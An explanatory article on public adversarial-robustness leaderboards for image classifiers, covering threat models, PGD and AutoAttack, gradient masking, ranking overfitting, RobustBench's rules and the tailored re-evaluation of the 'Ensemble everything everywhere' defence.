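# Designing public leaderboards for adversarial robustness: attack sets chosen by users, diagnostic plots and overfitting to the ranking

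## What a robustness leaderboard measures

A robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks machine-learning models by how often they still give the right answer after someone has deliberately altered their inputs to make them fail. The best-studied leaderboards cover image classifiers, which are programs that name what is in a picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used one, and *VanillaBench* (2026) drew 98 models from its largest table alone. Most entries are defences, meaning models, or ways of training or running them, that are intended to withstand altered inputs.

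An ordinary leaderboard needs a set of test inputs with known answers. A robustness leaderboard also needs a method for altering those inputs, and that method causes most of the difficulty. A model can rank high because it is hard to fool or because the method is poor, and the score looks the same in both cases.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for a person to notice could alter a network's output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that a well-known image classifier gave a photograph by shifting the pixel values by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record.

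Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Take a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change grows with n even though each value still moves by only ε, and images have thousands of values.

The limit on how much an attacker may change an input is a convention, and the threat model states it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer or one in particular. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Without stated limits, a claim of robustness is either impossible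 to test or trivially false, because an attacker who may shift every pixel by half the brightness scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

For images, the limit on capability is usually set with a norm, which reduces a list of changes to one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes. The perturbation size ε is the largest value of the chosen norm that an attack may reach.

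CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (some papers write it as 0.031 or 8), which means the attacker can change every value by up to 8 on the original scale. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

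An attacker who uses that whole allowance produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. The ℓ2 size is well over the 0.5 that RobustBench's ℓ2 table for CIFAR-10 allows. Conversely, a shift of 0.5 in one colour value of one pixel fits the ℓ2 budget but is sixteen times too large for the ℓ∞ budget. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a leaderboard keeps a separate table for each. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model which resists small changes spread across the image may be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few pixels, the kind that ℓ1 limits permit.

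A white-box attacker has the complete model and can compute anything from its internals, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks work partly because adversarial examples transfer between models. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that examples made for one network often fool another that was trained differently. Black-box attacks are still a much milder test. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the same seven-step attack on one CIFAR-10 network with and without direct access to it. The network's accuracy was 86.0% when they built the altered images on a separate copy with ordinary training, and 50.0% when they attacked the network directly. RobustBench assumes white-box access, in line with the old security principle that a designer should not count on keeping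 the method secret.

Carlini and colleagues call norm limits of this sort a "highly limited" picture of real attackers, but think that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Robust accuracy and why nobody computes it exactly

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a classifier f, n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a budget ε in norm p:

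robust accuracy = (1/n) · (number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε)

The word "every" makes this a worst-case measure for each image, since a single δ that causes an error is enough to count the image as a failure. The figure is still an average over images, and it treats an image that fails at 1/255 the same as one that fails only at 8/255. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) criticizes statements such as "90% robust accuracy" for leaving out how fragile the weakest inputs are.

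Checking every δ directly is infeasible. At ε = 8/255 each colour value can take up to 17 levels, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. Methods that analyse the network instead of trying images one by one can also face too many cases. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and a straightforward proof has to consider both possibilities for each unit, which can mean 2ⁿ cases for n units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Its tool handled networks of 300 units, ten times larger than earlier tools could handle but still far smaller than the image classifiers on a leaderboard.

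So leaderboards run attacks, which search for a harmful δ. A successful search proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search may have missed a harmful δ that exists. The share of images on which every attack fails is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and each further attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Certified methods prove a lower bound instead, but Croce and colleagues left them out of RobustBench because those bounds often fall far below the true value.

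### How attacks and defences work

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each input value to raise the loss fastest. For the ℓ∞ norm the procedure is:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
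3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection and L is the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single large step of size ε, which is quick but much weaker.

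Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A better search for adversarial images lowered the same network's measured robustness by more than ten percentage points.

The network owed its robustness to adversarial training. In this method, the trainer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered images, and repeats the process with new attacks on the updated network. Formally, this is a min-max problem in which the trainer chooses the weights that minimise the loss at the worst permitted δ. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where a network of the same type reached 95.2% with normal training. When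 Croce and colleagues analysed their leaderboard, the best entries in the norm-based tables still used variants of adversarial training.

Other defences have scored well because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist nearby. PGD depends entirely on the gradient in step 2, so its search fails if that gradient is zero, random or misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking.

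*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an especially simple way for an attack to fail. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the model's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD stays where it started. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in much this condition. An improved version of PGD that used the usual loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% it reached on unaltered images. AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning, reduced the same model's accuracy to 40.22%. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test.

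Masking is common, and designers often introduce it unintentionally. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass, but in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs do not cover every case of masking.

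### Two sources of error

The main source of random error in an ordinary accuracy score is the choice of test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) calculates that with 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most about one percentage point either way. The error is as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it, and it shrinks with more images.

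A robustness score has that error and a second one, which comes from the attack used. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack causes. Obscurity can only make a model look more robust than it is, and adding test images does not reduce it. The most serious problem for a leaderboard is that obscurity varies between models, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores.

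Uesato and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 defence called PixelDefend scored 75% in the original style of evaluation, while adversarial training scored 47%. When they used an attack that estimates the gradient by trying small random changes, PixelDefend fell below 10%. Athalye and colleagues, working at about the same time with other techniques, measured 9% for PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training. A ranking based on the first scores would have put the weaker defence 28 points ahead.

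Smaller discrepancies are routine. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its scores came out about half a point above RobustBench's. For comparison, only 0.7 points separated first place from second in the snapshot of the main CIFAR-10 table that Croce and colleagues published. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, warns that reported robustness can depend as much on such choices of protocol as on the model.

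### Three ways to overfit a ranking

Once a leaderboard is public, people try to improve their rank on it. Ranking-driven overfitting is any gain in rank that does not carry over to new inputs, new attacks or real use. It takes three forms.

Developers overfit to a fixed test set when they use its scores to decide what to build next and their models come to suit those particular inputs. For example, a team might train fifty versions of a model, score them all on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and keep the winner's settings. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how overfitting happens in prediction contests, where each returned score leaks a little information about the hidden answers.

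A model is overfit to the ranking when it withstands the attacks that count towards its rank but fails against others that the same threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained networks only on images from the one-step attack. At larger values of ε, the networks learned to classify those images correctly but had no robustness to PGD.

Selective reporting means testing many models and publishing only the best score, which can raise a developer's published score without a change to any model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous chatbot answers, and its rules did not require Meta to publish all the scores. Luck alone can make the best score too high. If 27 models are equally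 good and each score has an independent random error of about half a point, the best score will on average be about one point too high.

Every leaderboard is open to selective reporting and to overfitting on the test inputs. Overfitting to the scored attacks arises only where the score depends on an attack. The usual remedy of collecting fresh test images does not fix it, because a masked gradient keeps the attack from finding adversarial examples in new images just as well as in old ones. A different attack is needed to expose the problem. Fresh images would remove the effect of luck from a selectively reported score, but only a full record of submissions would show how many other attempts the developer had left out.

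## RobustBench: one fixed set of attacks and one ranking

RobustBench addresses the problem of weak attacks by running the same four strong attacks on every model it ranks. It also excludes types of models that those attacks cannot test reliably.

### How AutoAttack works

Before AutoAttack, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attack that tested it, including its step size, its loss and its number of steps. Croce and Hein found that a poor step size or loss could make PGD fail, and that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could end up with unreliable figures. They therefore fixed every setting in advance, for all models, datasets and norms. A user supplies the model, the images, the norm and ε, and AutoAttack runs four attacks:

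1. APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss (cross-entropy) and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point it has found.
2. APGD-T runs the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that is every wrong class.
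3. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes. It succeeds if that change is within ε.
4. Square Attack is a black-box attack. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries, and it uses no gradient at all.

The loss in APGD-T avoids the vanishing gradients that very large class scores can cause. Croce and Hein call it the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, for class scores z and correct class y, it is

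DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand gives −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. The targeted version uses the score of the chosen wrong class in the numerator and changes the denominator.

The attacks run in the order listed, each only on the images the model still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues illustrate this in their software documentation with two attacks and 50 images. The model classified 46 correctly before the attacks. The first attack made it misclassify 19 of these, and the second made it misclassify one of the remaining 27, so accuracy fell from 92% to 54% and then to 52%. With all four attacks and all 10,000 test images, the same model's accuracy was 59.53%.

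An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The results below, from Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough. Each figure is the percentage of images still classified correctly.

| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. (2019) | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
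| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Pang et al. (2020) | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao et al. (2020) | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On Pang et al.'s model, APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD-T reduced it to zero. FAB-T left accuracy on Xiao et al.'s model at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. On Wang and Zhang's model, different attacks succeeded on different images, so accuracy under all the attacks combined is nearly two points lower than under the strongest single attack.

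Fixed settings make scores comparable and stop a defender from picking a weak attack, accidentally or deliberately, but they cannot be the best for every model. Croce and Hein compared their automatic step size with six versions of PGD, using the same loss and number of steps. The automatic version beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. It lost mainly on models with gradient masking, where an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked better.

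### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers and compared the results with the published figures. Accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the original researchers obtained with an attack that required far more computation (PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each).

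The errors varied enough between models to change the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at exactly 8/255, the one with the highest published figure, 68.7%, fell to 36.45% and seventeenth place. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, seventeenth by published figures, rose to tenth because it lost only three percentage points.

These results describe the field in 2020. Since then, researchers have been able to run AutoAttack before they publish, which makes gross overestimates of robustness easier to catch but also lets them tune a defence to AutoAttack.

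### Which models RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues accept only models that a standard attack can be expected to test properly. They impose three restrictions:

- The model's gradient with respect to its input must in general be non-zero. A model that first rounds its input to a few levels breaks this rule, because a tiny nudge changes nothing and PGD has no direction to follow. Testing such a model takes either a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or an attack that someone has designed around that particular rounding step.
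- The model must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. If a model has a random component, an image may pass on one run and fail on the next, and robust accuracy then needs a different definition. The randomness also adds noise to the gradient. Attackers can average over many runs, but this is not always enough.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. Some defences solve a small search problem for each input before giving an answer. Computing a gradient through every step of that search is very difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually have to craft a special loss by hand.

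The restrictions can exclude effective defences. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that some certified methods depend on it. They decided that reliable scores mattered more than accepting every kind of defence, and they say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds.

RobustBench excludes randomized models, even though Croce and Hein had already adapted AutoAttack to them by averaging 20 gradients at each step. In all nine of their tests, the adapted attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published evaluation, and in seven the drop was more than ten points. But these results show only that the published evaluations were too weak, not that the new figures are close to the true robust accuracy.

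A new entry also needs a public paper or preprint describing the method and a checkpoint (the file of trained weights). With the checkpoint, the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the submitter's figure. They may temporarily list a model without a checkpoint, but they mark its score as unverified and can remove it later.

Submitters may ask the organisers to keep a checkpoint private, but most do not, and RobustBench offers more than 80 models for download. Outsiders need access to a model to test its score with a white-box attack, so they cannot check private entries this way, even though these entries are still ranked.

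### What the columns guard against

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, shows what a defence gives up to gain robustness. In the CIFAR-10 table that RobustBench displayed in April 2026, one certified model has a robust accuracy of 32.64% and a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The fifth-placed model leads the sixth by about one point in robust accuracy but trails it by about two in clean accuracy, so a user who expects few attacks might prefer the sixth.

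The AutoAttack column gives every model's result on the same test. A second column gives the best known accuracy, the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has produced. RobustBench ranks models by this second column. The lowest figure is always the closest to the model's true robust accuracy, and anyone who finds a better attack can submit it.

The best known figure is below the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 98 defences in the table. The difference is less than 0.4 points for twelve of them and between 2 and 11 points for the other four, in each case after further attacks of a kind that the standard run does not include. Three of these four have AutoAttack scores among the five highest, so the corrections have a large effect at the top of the ranking.

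The two columns agree for the remaining 82 defences. This could mean that AutoAttack found nearly all the adversarial examples there were to find, or that nobody has tried a stronger attack. The table does not show which.

The columns for extra data and architecture help readers judge why a model did well. One 2020 paper trained the same large network with and without extra images and reported robust accuracies of 65.87% and 57.14%, respectively. A 2021 paper used 100 million synthetic images to train networks of three sizes, which scored 66.10%, 63.38% and 58.50%. In both papers the spread is larger than the gap between first and tenth place, so someone comparing training methods needs to hold data and network size constant.

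The extra-data column does this imperfectly, because it does not count synthetic images. The top model trained on 300 million of them, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, but the table marks it as using no extra data. The number appears only in a note under the paper's title.

### The reliability flag

Another column warns that an AutoAttack score may be too high. A black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is a known sign of gradient masking, so AutoAttack raises the warning when Square Attack, the black-box attack it runs last, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000).

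Croce and colleagues added the flag because of Xiao et al.'s model, a network whose layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. AutoAttack reduced the model's robust accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of that drop, over fifty times the threshold. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. According to a note in RobustBench's table, a tailored attack on a different network with the same defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

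The warning flag was right in the case that inspired it, but its wider record is mixed. Of the four defences with large corrections in the April 2026 table, two carry the flag. The other two, both versions of a method called MeanSparse, did not trigger it. This weakness is predictable because the flag depends on Square Attack succeeding where the white-box attacks fail. If all four attacks fail, there is no warning. About a third of the entries have no flag result and are marked "Unknown".

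### RobustML and the shortage of volunteers

An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims about defences and invited the community to submit attacks on them, but ran no standard attack of its own. In principle this is the better test, because a person who studies a defence can find weaknesses that a fixed procedure misses. But Croce and colleagues report that people submitted attacks too rarely, and that the site stopped giving a full picture of the field. If nobody had attacked a defence, readers could not tell whether it was hard to break.

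AutoAttack gives every RobustBench entry at least one serious independent test from the start, and tailored attacks can then improve on it. On RobustBench's website, the organisers describe the two as complementary and argue that tailored attacks take a great deal of time and by definition cannot be standardised. RobustBench still needs volunteers for its "best known" column, but it can publish a usable ranking even when few come forward.

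### Is the standard test unrealistically strong?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 changes images so heavily that a simple detector would catch nearly all of them. They say such attacks would rarely succeed in practice, and that a benchmark built on them could hold back useful defences.

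They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 without any defence and attacked it with AutoAttack and five other methods. They then trained a detector to tell altered images from originals by their frequency patterns, meaning how much fine and coarse detail they contain. An attack succeeded on an image if the altered image both fooled the network and escaped the detector. When the detector also had access to the network's internal values, AutoAttack succeeded on 0.33% of images. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the network, succeeded on 47% and 41%.

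The same experiment suggests that the cause is using the full budget, not AutoAttack in particular. Ordinary PGD and the one-step attack both succeeded on 0% of images, and a third attack of the same family on 0.67%. These attacks change the image as much as the budget allows, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop soon after the network makes a mistake. An undefended network makes mistakes after very small changes, so an attack that uses all of ε = 8/255 changes the image much more than it needs to. Lorenz and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models, which fill the leaderboard and take larger changes to fool.

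Their attacks were also not designed to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about it could look for changes that fool both the network and the detector, and RobustBench's white-box rule assumes an attacker with that knowledge. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on whether the change that AutoAttack finds is easy to detect, since any harmful change within the budget counts.

Their doubts about the test conditions are harder to answer. They repeated the tests with smaller values of ε on other image collections and still found AutoAttack's images easy to detect. Detection also improved with resolution. On a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a detector that saw only the images missed 11% of AutoAttack's at 32 by 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 by 64. This is some reason to doubt that results on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures carry over to realistic ones. Croce and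 colleagues say that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the five highest robust accuracies in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table were 73.71%, 73.10%, 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th, with 44.04%. The top model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which studied how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large ones that industrial laboratories train at great expense. Much of the progress in the table therefore reflects computing power as well as better ideas.

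The top two models are only 0.61 points apart, and each score has a sampling error of about ±0.9 points, though the error on the difference is smaller because both models are tested on the same images. The second-placed model is a modified copy of the first, and its AutoAttack score of 75.28% would have put it first. The order may also change at other values of ε.

The top two models in the ImageNet table in Croce and colleagues' documentation score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 that their instructions specify. Small choices of procedure can also change the ranking. In 2022 the organisers removed an unnecessary resizing step from another ImageNet test, which uses naturally corrupted images, and the top two entries swapped places.

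Activity on the leaderboard has slowed. The newest entries in the April 2026 table date from 2024. In late summer 2025, the open-source software directory ecosyste.ms listed the last change to RobustBench's code as 31 March 2025 and the last package release as 11 April 2025.

Researchers still build on the models. In 2026 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* described a new final layer for the leading CIFAR-10 model and reported a robust accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 74.1% for the original under the same protocol. That would be a record, but it is not directly comparable with the scores in the table because it comes from an attack procedure devised for this defence. The new layer interferes with the gradient, and its designer warns that standard gradient attacks would overstate its robustness.

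## A defence that passed the standard attack and failed a tailored one

AutoAttack tests every model the same way, so it can miss a weakness peculiar to one design. A well-documented example is the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The paper reports a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, enough for third place on RobustBench at the time. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, it reports about 48%, some five points above the leading entry. The defence did not use adversarial training, which the best RobustBench entries relied on.

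Later that year, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a public version of the model with methods adapted to it. Its accuracy fell to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their inspiration from the human eye, which moves constantly and sees the same object at many levels of blur. Their defence makes four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges the small ones to full size again, and feeds all four to the network together. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and adds random noise. Without the shifts and colour changes, the copy at size d is

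x_d = enlarge(shrink(x, d) + noise₁) + noise₂

The noise is new on every run, so the network can give different answers to the same image.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. A deep network processes an image in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces an answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the output of each layer and then attacked the network in the usual way. The attack fooled the last few layers, but the classifiers on earlier layers lost little accuracy. A combination of layers should therefore be harder to fool than the last layer alone.

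Averaging the layers' scores would be the obvious way to combine them, but one layer with a very large wrong score can dominate an average. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a replacement called CrossMax, which works in three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that the best score for every class is also 0.
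3. For each class, take the k-th highest score across the layers as the final score. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose three layers give "cat" scores of 4, 3 and 0, and "dog" scores of 1, 1 and 20, because an attacker has fooled the third layer. The averages are 2.3 for cat and 7.3 for dog, so dog wins. After step 1 of CrossMax, the scores are 0, 0 and −20 for cat and −3, −2 and 0 for dog. Step 2 changes nothing here. With k = 2, the final scores are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins. The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid does not set the price.

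Fort and Lakshminarayanan had some reasons to think the robustness was real. They compared variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was very likely not masking gradients. They also found that when they changed an image to make the network assign it to a particular class, the result looked like that class to a person. This is often true of adversarially trained models, whereas the same procedure on ordinary networks produces what looks like noise.

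They ran the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised models, but only on small samples because it was slow. The 72% figure comes from 128 images, so the sampling error is about eight points either way. A second version of the defence, with some adversarial training added, scored 78% on the same number of images, which would have been a record.

### The tailored attack, step by step

Zhang and colleagues combined the work of two teams that had studied the defence separately. One team included Croce and Hein, the designers of AutoAttack. The models with the highest published scores were not available, so the researchers trained a version of the defence with the official code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the figures published with the code.

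They used 100 test images and repeated every measurement ten times. They also attacked images that the model had initially misclassified, because a randomised model may classify them correctly on the next run. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs. A plus sign marks a change added to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
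|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 ± 2.8 | 64.1 ± 2.4 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 ± 2.3 | 47.9 ± 2.7 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 ± 2.0 | 34.6 ± 4.0 |
| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 22.2 ± 2.1 |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.5 |
| + more averaging and steps, different loss | 11.3 ± 2.5 | 13.8 ± 2.1 |
| APGD with transfer and averaging | 16.4 ± 2.2 | 16.8 ± 1.3 |
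| + larger budget at the start | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 16.0 ± 1.5 |
| + 1,000 steps in total | 13.8 ± 2.5 | 15.9 ± 1.7 |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9 ± 2.4 | 13.6 ± 1.4 |

Plain PGD with many steps already did better than AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps helped it cope with the noise. The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax. The researchers built adversarial images against a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores instead, then tested those images on the real defence.

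This step also showed that CrossMax was masking the gradient. Accuracy under attack was lower without CrossMax, which could mean either that it made the model robust or that it misled the attack. If it had made the model robust, images built against the copy without CrossMax should have failed against the original. Instead, they worked better than images built against the original directly.

Step 3 of CrossMax is the likely reason. The final score for a class depends mainly on whichever layer ranks k-th for it, so the gradient gives the attacker little information about the other layers. A small change to the image can also make a different layer rank k-th. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect. An average depends on all the layers, so its gradient is a steadier guide. The copy and the original share the same layers, so an image that fools one often fools the other.

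Random noise causes a different problem. Each gradient describes the network under one particular draw of noise, which will not occur again. The standard answer is to run the network K times on the same image and average the gradients:

g = (1/K) · [∇L(x, y; r₁) + … + ∇L(x, y; r_K)]

where r₁ to r_K are separate draws of the noise. The average points in a direction that raises the loss under most draws. In a small test on 32 images, accuracy kept falling as K rose but showed no consistent improvement beyond 100. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages only 20.

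The second team started from AutoAttack's APGD. The team let the attack use three times the permitted budget, ε, for the first 30% of the steps and twice the budget for the next 30%, then brought the image back within ε for the rest. APGD already includes this option, but it is off by default.

With a sample of 100 images and an accuracy of 11%, the sampling error is about six points either way, so the results don't show which team's attack was better, but they clearly show a fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. The results also don't show how the larger unreleased models would have performed, though those models used CrossMax and random noise too.

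### Two checks that would have warned readers

Zhang and colleagues identified two existing tests that could have exposed the problem without a full tailored attack. The simpler one plots the loss around an image x as a surface over two directions, where d₁ points towards a known adversarial example and d₂ is a random direction at right angles to d₁. The height of the surface at (α, β) is the loss at x + α·d₁ + β·d₂.

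PGD needs a surface that rises fairly steadily towards the adversarial example. The surface for this defence was covered in large spikes, so the slope at any one point was a poor guide to the way up. When the researchers fixed the noise, the surface became much smoother, but a significant dip remained that could still trap an attack. Averaging over many draws of noise also removed most of the large spikes but left small ones.

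Such a plot is quick to read, but it covers only one image and a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions. It also requires a known adversarial example to set d₁. It is better for explaining why an attack failed than for certifying that an attack was strong enough.

The other check is a unit test for the attack, which Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed earlier. In software, a unit test runs one component on a problem with a known answer. Here the component is the attack, and the problem is a modified model in which adversarial examples definitely exist:

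1. Take the defended network and replace its final layer with a new, untrained one.
2. Train the new layer so that every test image has a nearby image, within the permitted budget, that the network puts in a different class.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network.
4. Count how often it finds an adversarial example. Every failure is a mistake by the attack, because one is known to exist.

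The test guaranteed that every image had an adversarial example, but the attack used in the defence's original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images. A score of 72% from such an attack is weak evidence of the model's robustness.

The unit test seems the more useful of the two for a leaderboard, because it gives a number and does not require anyone to break the defence first. It would also cover randomised models. RobustBench's reliability flag does not help with these, because the version of AutoAttack for randomised models leaves out Square Attack. A high pass rate would still not prove that an evaluation was sound, since adversarial examples may be easier to find in the modified network than in the real one.

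A leaderboard could also screen automatically for gradient masking. In *AUTO-ART* (2026), Talluri, an independent researcher, describes software that checks for masking before running compute-intensive attacks, and reports that it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure accounts for false alarms but not for the masked models the software missed, which matter more for a ranking.

Neither the human-looking images nor the biological inspiration was a reliable sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the defence's gradients often look meaningful to people, but they note that the same was true of an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also turned out to have little robustness.

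### The attack had a bug as well

The first version of the re-evaluation contained an error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage limited the change to 8/255 from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach k × 8/255 after k stages. This allowed changes ten times too large, or nearly a third of the full brightness range. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug, and the researchers corrected their results.

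The error matters for leaderboards because an attack that breaks the rules, unlike a weak one, makes a model look too fragile, and no later attack will raise its score. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accepted score, so one faulty submission could lower a good model's rank until somebody noticed it.

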